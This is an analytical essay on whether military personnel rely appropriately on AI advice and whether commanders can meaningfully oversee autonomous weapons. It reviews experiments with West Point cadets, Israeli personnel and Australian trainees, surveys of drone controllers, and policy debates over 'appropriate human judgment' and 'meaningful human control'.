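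A military version could use the tractor story. Soldiers would rate their trust in the captain and the drone, read about the strike and the result of an inquiry, and then rate both again. One group would read that the inquiry blamed the captain's planning, another that it blamed the software update, and a third that it found no one at fault. If blaming the captain protects trust in the drone, the first group should trust the drone more than the second. That extra trust would be justified if the inquiry was honest. But if the army had blamed the captain to keep the drone in service, the soldiers would be trusting a drone that still cannot recognise a tractor.

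The researchers could add a fourth group, in which the captain publicly accepts responsibility although the inquiry blames the software. Some soldiers might trust that captain more than they did before the strike, because they would have seen evidence of the captain's integrity, even though they would have no new reason to think the drone is safe.

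## Whether military personnel rely on machine advice when they should

Soldiers who trust a weapon because a careful commander is in charge of it depend on that commander to know when the machine is right or wrong.

Most warnings have been about officers accepting too much of a machine's advice. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that people might surrender their judgment to an automated system in a nuclear crisis, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar worries about the speed of current targeting. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. Researchers have recently begun to test this assumption on military personnel.

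### Telling good reliance from bad

Such a test needs a task with a known right answer, and it has to record what people think before they get any advice. Suppose an officer decides that an aircraft is friendly and the software then calls it hostile. The officer can switch or stay, and the software can be right or wrong:

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
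| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The officer must also be able to check the advice. If cloud hides the aircraft completely, an officer who follows wrong advice is just unlucky. Some participants should get the same advice from a human, because someone who defers to any confident adviser isn't biased towards machines in particular.

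Researchers need both error rates. An officer who accepts everything never shows algorithm aversion, and an officer who rejects everything never shows automation bias.

How often people should give way depends on how good they are at the task and how good the adviser is. Suppose an officer working alone is right 77 percent of the time, the software is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be right:

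- The software is right and the officer wrong in 0.95 × 0.23 = 21.9 percent of all cases.
- The officer is right and the software wrong in 0.05 × 0.77 = 3.9 percent of all cases.

The software is right in about 85 percent of disagreements, so an officer with no other information should switch to its answer. If the software were right only half the time overall, it would be right in 23 percent of disagreements, and the officer should keep the first answer.

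### Cadets and aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The cadets began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned immediately whether they were right.

Ten real rounds followed, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. Cadets could still see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but one of the three features could be missing altogether in the harder ones.

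After most answers, the cadets received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst. They read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or that the testing and training were still under way. They could then change their answer. The computer randomly chose the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, the cadets instead learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

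For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the public, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio is similar in both.

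Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human one (6.1 percent), and the difference could be chance. The young members of the public did not respond clearly to either the testing description or the type of adviser.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, since a well-tested adviser normally deserves more weight. In this experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time, as often as the other one, so the cadets were reacting sensibly to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy.

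**How often people followed wrong advice.** In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 12 percent.

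The study reports algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's, and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This result is probably an artefact of the counting, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switch to it. A cadet who was right from the start and then got the same answer from the AI therefore seems to count as averse to algorithms.

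The figures also suggest that the study counted cadets as averse to advice they already agreed with. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, whether or not the cadet already agreed with it. The AI should have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and the study counts 229 of them as aversion. But cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258. The AI could then have corrected a mistake in roughly 59 rounds, and cadets turned down the correction in about 30 of them.

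This estimate is very rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, a rejection rate of about half in a few dozen rounds is much weaker evidence of aversion than the published figure suggests. The public made more mistakes in practice, so the AI probably had more to correct, yet the public's rate of "aversion" was no lower. Cadets may therefore have used correct advice better than the public. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this difference but thought they had not found it.

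Turning down the AI was also a reasonable policy here, because when a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right half the time, the AI is usually wrong.

The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. A commander makes this kind of error when he or she stops looking for civilians because the software hasn't flagged any.

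### How well the cadets and the public match

The cadets and the public sample were close in age, and everyone had been to university. But women made up 28 percent of the cadets and 57 percent of the public sample, and 59 percent of the cadets had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public sample. The public sample also came from nine countries.

The public also identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose little by following advice. Some of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may therefore be an accurate view of their own ability.

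Kahn and colleagues partly deal with this by adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets still made fewer mistakes, and none of these other factors had a clear effect.

That result counts against the idea that cadets did better because they know more about AI, since people who knew more did not make fewer mistakes in this comparison. However, the relationship could be curved, and a simple adjustment would then miss it. In the full survey of 9,000 people, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

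Something else about West Point could explain the difference, such as its military training, how it selects students, or cadets' expectation of doing this kind of work for a living. Cadets may also have learned to stick to a decision, which protects them from bad advice but would hurt them when the advice is good.

Kahn and colleagues defend the three-year gap between the surveys by arguing that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is convincing for the answers people gave before they got advice, but less so for how they reacted to an AI that contradicted them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so when they were surveyed, the cadets had had two and a half years of exposure to chatbots that sometimes present errors as fact, while the public had had a few weeks at most.

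The cadets' opinions fit this explanation. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. A new survey of American students of the same age would show how much of this difference is due to when the surveys were done.

Cadets and the public scored almost the same on the study's overall measure of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. An army that chose its operators by a trust questionnaire alone would have missed this difference.

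### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a decision closer to a commander's. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that armed forces have used for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for participants to assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts, and for the researchers to compare how much participants deferred to each.

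Shereshevsky writes that participants were readier to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on one study.

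The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that features explaining the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion. According to a reader's comment on the same page, the explanations came in the second experiment, where each strike came with three pieces of source data. If the first experiment had no explanations, the comparison is between two experiments rather than between randomly assigned groups in one, and other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the reduction.

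Participants were not necessarily wrong to reject the AI's targets more often than the analysts'. If the AI's targets were less reliable, this suspicion would have saved lives.

For the same reason, a higher approval rate does not prove that explanations help. Take an invented system that recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are on real military targets and 20 are mistakes:

| | Real targets approved | Mistakes approved | Total approved |
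|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation that helps people check | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Both explanations reduce aversion by about the same amount, but almost four times as many mistakes get through with one as with the other. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be the better outcome. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

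The reader's comment also reports higher approval of strikes among men, people with conservative politics and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy. An officer without automation bias can therefore still approve strikes for bad reasons.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The West Point cadets treated advice from an AI and a human almost alike, while the Israelis preferred the human's advice. One likely reason is that the cadets could check the advice, because in the easier rounds they could see the aircraft themselves. The Israelis lost their preference for humans once they had more details about the target. This suggests that people look at the source of advice when they have little else to judge it by.

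The stakes also differed. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft on a screen harmed nobody, even within the scenario. The Israelis were deciding whether to approve an attack, and their aversion grew with the expected harm to civilians. People may accept a machine's identification of a target but want a human to decide whether to destroy it, much as citizens in the nine-country survey objected mainly to autonomy in killing.

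The studies also measured different things. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people abandoned their own answer, while the Israeli team compared approvals of strikes. A group can be reluctant on average to approve an AI's targets and still include some people who accept nearly all of them. The Israeli finding of "no automation bias" is therefore compatible with the 8 percent error rate at West Point.

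Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza had drawn fierce public criticism, which could also have made the Israeli participants more suspicious of such systems or more careful about what they told researchers.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes and the clarity of the picture in the same aircraft task. Some officers would only identify the aircraft, while others would decide whether to shoot it down with passengers possibly on board. Within each group, some would see a clear picture and others a blurred one. If officers prefer a human adviser because they can't check the advice themselves, the preference should appear with blurred pictures, whatever the stakes. If they prefer one because of the stakes, it should appear whenever passengers might die, however clear the picture.

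### Shoot or don't shoot

In the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached the team. They aimed with a computer mouse and clicked to fire.

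Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels on the objects, in the style of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how well the trainees did, compared with no labels. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw over the labels. The researchers had also told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore them.

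The trainees did not always judge correctly by eye, however. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes), trainees who saw the clearer version of the first series decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot a stranger holding a camera. Following a correct label could have prevented many of those shots.

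In the second series, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time in the clearer clips, so labels had little room to help. The study was also so small that, for the clips with a camera, a correct label could have raised or lowered the share of correct decisions by about nine percentage points without the study detecting it.

The labels named an object but left the decision to the trainee, which makes them easier to ignore than a recommendation to fire. The AI advice in Salatino and colleagues' experiment did influence cadets, at least in morally difficult cases. Officers may be hardest to influence when they think they can see the answer for themselves, even if they are mistaken.

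### Ground controllers and crewed aircraft

The idea that military personnel turn to humans when danger rises predates these experiments. *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2019) examined ground troops' trust in drones through a survey of about 450 Americans who help to direct air strikes. Almost 90 percent preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to an armed drone when the enemy was close and friendly fire was a serious risk. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were in danger, 63 percent preferred the piloted aircraft.

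These drones had human pilots, so the survey did not measure automation bias or algorithm aversion in the strict sense. It is still relevant because respondents preferred crewed aircraft most strongly when a mistake could kill their own side, just as the Israelis preferred human intelligence most strongly when a strike could kill civilians.

Drone crews and former controllers attacked the findings as soon as Macdonald and Schneider described them. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) argued that most respondents had probably had little experience with armed drones and were repeating stereotypes about them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, they counted one documented case of a drone hitting American troops and dozens involving crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft flew many more missions, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference. But if drones were safer for troops on the ground,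 the controllers' preference for crewed aircraft was a mistake.

Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, raised problems with the method:

- The survey ran in 2014 and 2015, before drone crews had proved themselves in the war against Islamic State.
- Respondents recruited other respondents, so the sample may have consisted of groups of like-minded colleagues.
- Some respondents were observers, who help with targeting but have no authority to control an air strike.

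Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew drones, also argued that controllers' behaviour contradicted the survey. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at serious risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Controllers who asked for such strikes were willing to rely on drones. But the drones' small missiles suited close-range fighting in cities, which may explain the figure better than trust does. Controllers may still have preferred a crewed aircraft if one with an equally small missile had been available.

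In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) replied that they had wanted to explain the controllers' perceptions, not to establish whether those perceptions were accurate. That is a fair answer to some of the criticism, but it also means the survey cannot show whether controllers relied on drones as much as they should have.

On average, only 20 percent of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with more drone experience than this were slightly keener on drones, but the difference could easily be chance. Preference for drones was twice as high among respondents who had more contact than average with drone pilots, though this difference also fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.11). If the difference is real, troops came to trust drones partly by getting to know their pilots.

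CNAS (2018), an American think tank, attributed some of the distrust to engineering limits. Drone pilots saw the battlefield through a "soda straw", a sharp but very narrow view that better drones could widen. Better sensors would not reassure a controller who wants someone overhead to share the danger.

### From these participants to commanders

None of these studies tested commanders as a group. The cadets were not yet officers, the analysts in the experiments were only the supposed source of the advice, and the controllers guide strikes that someone else authorises. The Israeli participants came closest to commanders because they approved or refused attacks, but the researchers describe them only as military personnel.

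Experience could make commanders better or worse than cadets at judging when to rely on machine advice. The senior officers Lushenko studied trusted AI less than the cadets did, which might make them less prone to automation bias but more prone to algorithm aversion. Officers who are used to being in charge may also resent taking direction from a machine. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) treats the wish for agency and control as one source of the aversion.

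Long use of a good system can also make people complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The West Point adviser was right half the time, and ten rounds were too few for the cadets to grow complacent. A commander whose software has been right for six months may be much less alert than they were.

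Commanders also set the procedures that tell their staff how far to rely on a system, and experiments on individual advice-taking can't capture those decisions. If the procedures require too much reliance, even an unbiased operator who follows them will accept wrong targets. Kahn and colleagues think something similar happened with Israel's Lavender system. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve each target were probably wrong, and that how the system was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

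A commander using an autonomous weapon gets advice before launch, as test results and assurances that the weapon can recognise a tank in the local terrain, but no recommendation about each target. The most relevant finding is therefore that West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser they were told was well tested. A commander who does the same will be right to trust the weapon if the tests were done honestly and still apply.

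## What the evidence on trust means for human oversight

Armed forces often answer worries about military AI by pointing to the officer in charge. NDTV reported that when Bloomberg asked about American plans to let AI start some actions by itself, a Pentagon official replied that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". A government could defend an autonomous weapon in the same way, by telling people they don't need to trust the machine if they trust its commander.

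The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The commander understands the weapon well enough to know when it is likely to fail.
2. The commander has time to intervene before it does harm.
3. The commander can stop it.
4. The commander answers for what it does.
5. A trustworthy commander in this position will prevent most mistakes and take responsibility for the rest, so the weapon is acceptable.

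The commander's character matters only in the last step of the argument. The premises describe the commander's situation, and even an honest and careful officer can lack the knowledge, the time or the radio link.

Most of the evidence on the premises comes from the war in Ukraine, and some comes from a US congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, which both campaign for stricter rules. The witnesses' testimony is informed opinion and deserves less weight than measurements.

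### Does the commander understand the weapon?

Commanders learn about a drone's faults largely from its operators, who are a prime target in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Such losses leave officers without most of the people who could warn them about faults in the drones they may still have.

The enemy also keeps changing the conditions in which these weapons operate. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek report on the British debate about autonomous weapons. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions that Russian jamming may have disrupted the drones' autonomous systems. If so, whoever launched them may have understood how they normally behave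 but not how they would behave under that jamming.

Officers without experience of a weapon have to rely on what others tell them about it, which works only if the others are right. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser that had been described favorably, even though its advice was wrong half the time.

### Is there time to intervene?

The time a human has to check each target depends on staffing as well as on the machine. If Ukraine's Avengers software identified its reported maximum of 12,000 enemy assets in a week, ten analysts on duty day and night would have about eight minutes to check each one, and two analysts would have less than two minutes. Ukraine is short of people, and The Cipher Brief puts its front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength.

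At the Washington hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, described how Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes. According to Oliverio, she and other witnesses warned that a button for approving a strike does not by itself give a human control over it. Minutes may be enough to check a parked tank against a recent photograph, but probably not to find out who lives in a house.

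An autonomous weapon may be acceptable even when there is no time for a human to approve each shot, as with Ukraine's Octopus interceptor. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every shot could lead to more deaths among soldiers and civilians. Because the targets carry no crew, a mistaken shot usually does much less harm than letting a target through. The case for the Octopus depends on its targets and its performance, and would be about as strong whatever people thought of the commander using it.

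### Can the commander stop it?

Many drones in the war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. An operator has usually chosen the target by then, so the loss of control matters mainly if something changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck the drone is about to hit.

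Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct human control. This is a serious problem for the argument that we can trust an autonomous weapon if we trust its commander. Armies want autonomy partly because radio links fail, but a stop command usually needs the same link, so the commander is least able to stop the drone when it is making the most decisions.

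Other weapons stay connected to a human operator. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while their operators controlled them from safer places. A commander could order those operators to cease fire, just as they could order human troops to.

### Does the commander answer for it?

The best support for this premise is legal. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for ensuring that any use of force is lawful, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap would question whether it is always fair to blame the commander.

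Even fair accountability does little to prevent a mistake once the weapon is out of reach. An officer who expects an inquiry has a reason to plan the launch carefully, but once the drone has lost contact, the officer can't change which vehicle it attacks.

### When the pace rises

A hypothetical weapon attacks the wrong target in 5 percent of engagements unless someone stops it. A commander reviews each engagement and stops 80 percent of these errors. In 1,000 engagements, the weapon makes 50 errors and the commander stops 40, leaving 10 wrong strikes, or 1 percent of engagements.

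Then the enemy launches an offensive. The commander now has seconds for each review instead of minutes and catches only 20 percent of the errors. Of the same 50 errors, the commander catches 10, and 40 wrong strikes remain. The general formula is:

wrong strikes = weapon's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Wrong strikes have risen from 1 percent to 4 percent of engagements, although the weapon works as well as before and the commander is just as careful a person. The total number of wrong strikes rises even faster because there are more engagements. If the unit goes from 100 engagements a week to 500, wrong strikes rise from one a week to 20.

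Soldiers may trust the commander as much as before, since they have seen nothing to make them doubt the commander's honesty or concern for them. Many will also see no wrong strikes. If errors are independent, a soldier who witnesses 20 engagements at the higher error rate of 4 percent has a 44 percent chance of seeing none (0.96²⁰).

These soldiers would be right to keep trusting their commander as a person, but not as a check on the weapon. Results from a survey with only a general question about trust in the commander would not distinguish between these two kinds of trust, so a general could not tell from them whether oversight was working.

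The example leaves out correct attacks that the commander calls off by mistake. If the commander stops 10 percent of the 950 correct attacks, 95 real targets escape, and some of them may later kill people. The Israeli personnel who were reluctant to approve a machine's targets might catch more errors than other officers, but they might also let more real targets go.

### A bad order and a reliable weapon

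Commanders also make mistakes, and a weapon can carry out a mistaken order perfectly. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one such mistake from Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. Ramos trusted them and authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

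Ramos understood his platoon's weapons, and he immediately told his superior that the decision and the responsibility were his. He seems to have been the kind of officer people have in mind when they argue from trust in a commander, but he was wrong about who was in front of those weapons.

Ramos concludes that a human should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians, though autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. This supports giving commanders better advice, but the 2009 case can be used to argue either for or against autonomous weapons, because human judgment failed.

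A missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026 killed at least 175 people, mostly children, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The article cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had provisionally held American forces responsible. The strike resulted from a targeting mistake during attacks on a neighbouring base that had once included the school building. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had checked. If the missile hit the building selected as its target, a more reliable missile would not have prevented the deaths.

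Bad orders can be added to the invented example. Suppose the commander sends the weapon against the wrong target or area in 20 of every 1,000 engagements, and nobody notices in time. The weapon can still make its own errors in the other 980:

| Weapon's error rate | Share of its errors caught | Wrong strikes from bad orders | Wrong strikes from the weapon | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
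| 5% | 80% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 39 | 59 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 0% | – | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A hurried commander with a much better weapon does about as well as an unhurried commander with the original one. But even a perfect weapon would still carry out the 20 wrong strikes that the commander ordered. Someone else has to catch those, such as a staff officer who knows there is now a school beside the base, or an operator who sees children in the yard and refuses to fire. An autonomous weapon can remove the operator's chance to refuse.

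Official promises about control often overlook the harm that a commander's mistake can cause. According to Semafor, one of America's top special operations officers urged troops to take care that AI uses violence only where they intend it. A weapon could meet that standard and still destroy a school if a commander targeted the school by mistake.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government says the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

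Human judgment in this sense covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a human to steer it or approve each target. Whoever authorises its use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander who sends a drone swarm into a valley for an hour to look for tanks could satisfy the directive without seeing a tank, if the weapon has passed its reviews and the commander has good reason to expect only enemy tanks there.

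Many of the directive's other requirements concern the premises of the argument from a trusted commander. The armed forces must train commanders to understand the weapon, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if its operating state later changes, for example through machine learning. The weapon must keep within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or prompt an operator for more instructions.

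The directive does more to ensure that commanders understand a weapon than to ensure that they have time to intervene. It sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of errors that humans must catch. In the invented example, an officer could argue that catching either 80 percent or 20 percent of errors was appropriate in the circumstances.

These terms come from the 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Pentagon must adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This requirement would keep machines from overriding officers, but a system that met it would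 also carry out a bad order.

### "Meaningful human control"

Many supporters of a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the Red Cross, campaign groups and many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow others only under such control.

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Its supporters usually mean that a human should know enough about the weapon and the likely targets, have time to think, and be able to limit the attack or call it off. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a human who approves everything without looking. A lieutenant who has three seconds to approve a strike can satisfy a rule requiring human approval, but hardly has meaningful control over the strike.

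Supporters disagree about how much the phrase requires. In the tank hunt in the valley, a strict reading would require the commander to be able to watch the swarm and call it back. On a looser reading, the commander need only know that the valley is empty of civilians and limit the hunt to a small area and a short time, which is about as much as the American directive requires.

"Appropriate" human judgment and "meaningful" human control differ more clearly when a fast battle makes control impossible. An American officer might argue that very little human judgment is appropriate in such a battle. Under the proposed treaty, a weapon that people could not meaningfully control would be illegal, however useful it was. Governments that expect to fight fast battles therefore have a reason to prefer the word "appropriate".

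Neither phrase requires commanders to be trustworthy or soldiers to trust them. That is sensible, because a lawyer can check whether an officer had a map, a radio link and four minutes to decide more easily than whether the officer was benevolent. Armies have to deal with character mainly through promotion, discipline and the right of subordinates to refuse unlawful orders.

### Must a human always choose the target?

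Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. TecnoAndroid reports that in February 2026 the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems because it considered them out of date.

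In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that Britain had to be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its enemies would not accept the same limits. According to Semafor, officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. But Carns said his position did not contradict existing policy, and he may be right. In a city, human involvement that suits the context could mean choosing each target, while on a ship under missile attack it could mean only switching the weapon on. The British debate is therefore partly about whether to change the rule and partly about what it already allows.

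By December the official wording had changed little. In an answer to Parliament, summarised in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. He also said that humans must be involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and attack targets, but he did not promise that a human would choose every target.

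International talks have moved slowly. On 5 September 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed on a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the negotiating text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but reports that negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander who can't predict or understand a weapon has little basis for judgment, and without traceability an inquiry may not be able to find out what the commander decided.

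On 21 November the convention's members agreed to draw up international rules over the next two years, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. KPBS reports that the Red Cross had wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a deal, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. For now, commanders remain bound by the ordinary law of war and their country's policy.

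### Trust as a political word

Official documents on these weapons often use the word "trust". In *Trusting technology to wage war*, Troath analyses British, American and Australian military documents and argues that this language helps armed forces get autonomous systems accepted. If the main problem is making the technology trustworthy, engineers and ethicists can solve it, and attention moves away from political questions about whom the weapons will attack and why.

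Troath builds on Maja Zehfuss's argument that talk of ethics has helped make wars seem legitimate instead of limiting their violence. Troath thinks talk of trust works similarly. It also contains an assumption that "we" will build trustworthy weapons and fight virtuously with them, while the enemy will not.

The armed forces have a reasonable case for building trust. Troath reports their view that without it, personnel will not use the weapons and the forces may lose public support. Even a reliable drone is of no use if personnel are afraid to switch it on. A November 2026 RUSI paper, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, similarly lists trust among the conditions for the success of a British plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

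An officer could also reply to Troath that elected politicians decide whom to fight, and that a document about software is the wrong place to discuss that decision. This is a fair defence of the document but a weaker defence of a campaign for public trust, because citizens who judge a weapon have good reason to ask how their government will use it. Troath's evidence also comes from the language of official documents, so it shows what they emphasise but not whether the emphasis changes anyone's mind.

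Still, Troath identifies a question that better technology cannot answer. Drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. If some of those drones hit the people their operators meant to hit, better image recognition would have made things worse. Soldiers and citizens can have excellent reasons to trust a weapon's aim and the officer's competence and still have good reason to oppose the attack.

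### Independent test results

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to improve oversight, such as giving commanders test results from people who neither make the weapon nor want to sell it. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), Cole and Wilkinson call for Britain to make testing mandatory.

In the invented example, halving the weapon's error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent would reduce wrong strikes at the faster pace from 4 to 2 percent. To get the same result through supervision, the commander would have to catch 60 percent of errors instead of 20. When a battle leaves no time for careful review, improving the weapon is probably easier than improving supervision.

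Commanders need to know more than whether a drone passed its tests. If a drone makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. It takes about 300 flawless trials to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent. The test report should therefore give the number of trials, as well as the terrain, weather, jamming and software version. A captain who knows that the testers used last month's software can ask what has changed, or keep the drone away from villages until someone has tested the new version.

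In a war like Ukraine's, jamming may change faster than testers can finish 300 trials. Commanders would then also need quick reports of failures from other units. These reports are less rigorous than trials, but they can warn commanders of a fault, such as an update that makes a weapon attack tractors, before anyone has calculated an error rate.

### Training that measures the humans

According to Oliverio, the ethics researcher Joe Chapa discussed training and audits at the Washington hearing. Training can teach officers what a weapon tends to mistake for a target. It can also make them overconfident, because finishing a course feels like evidence of skill even if they catch no more errors afterwards.

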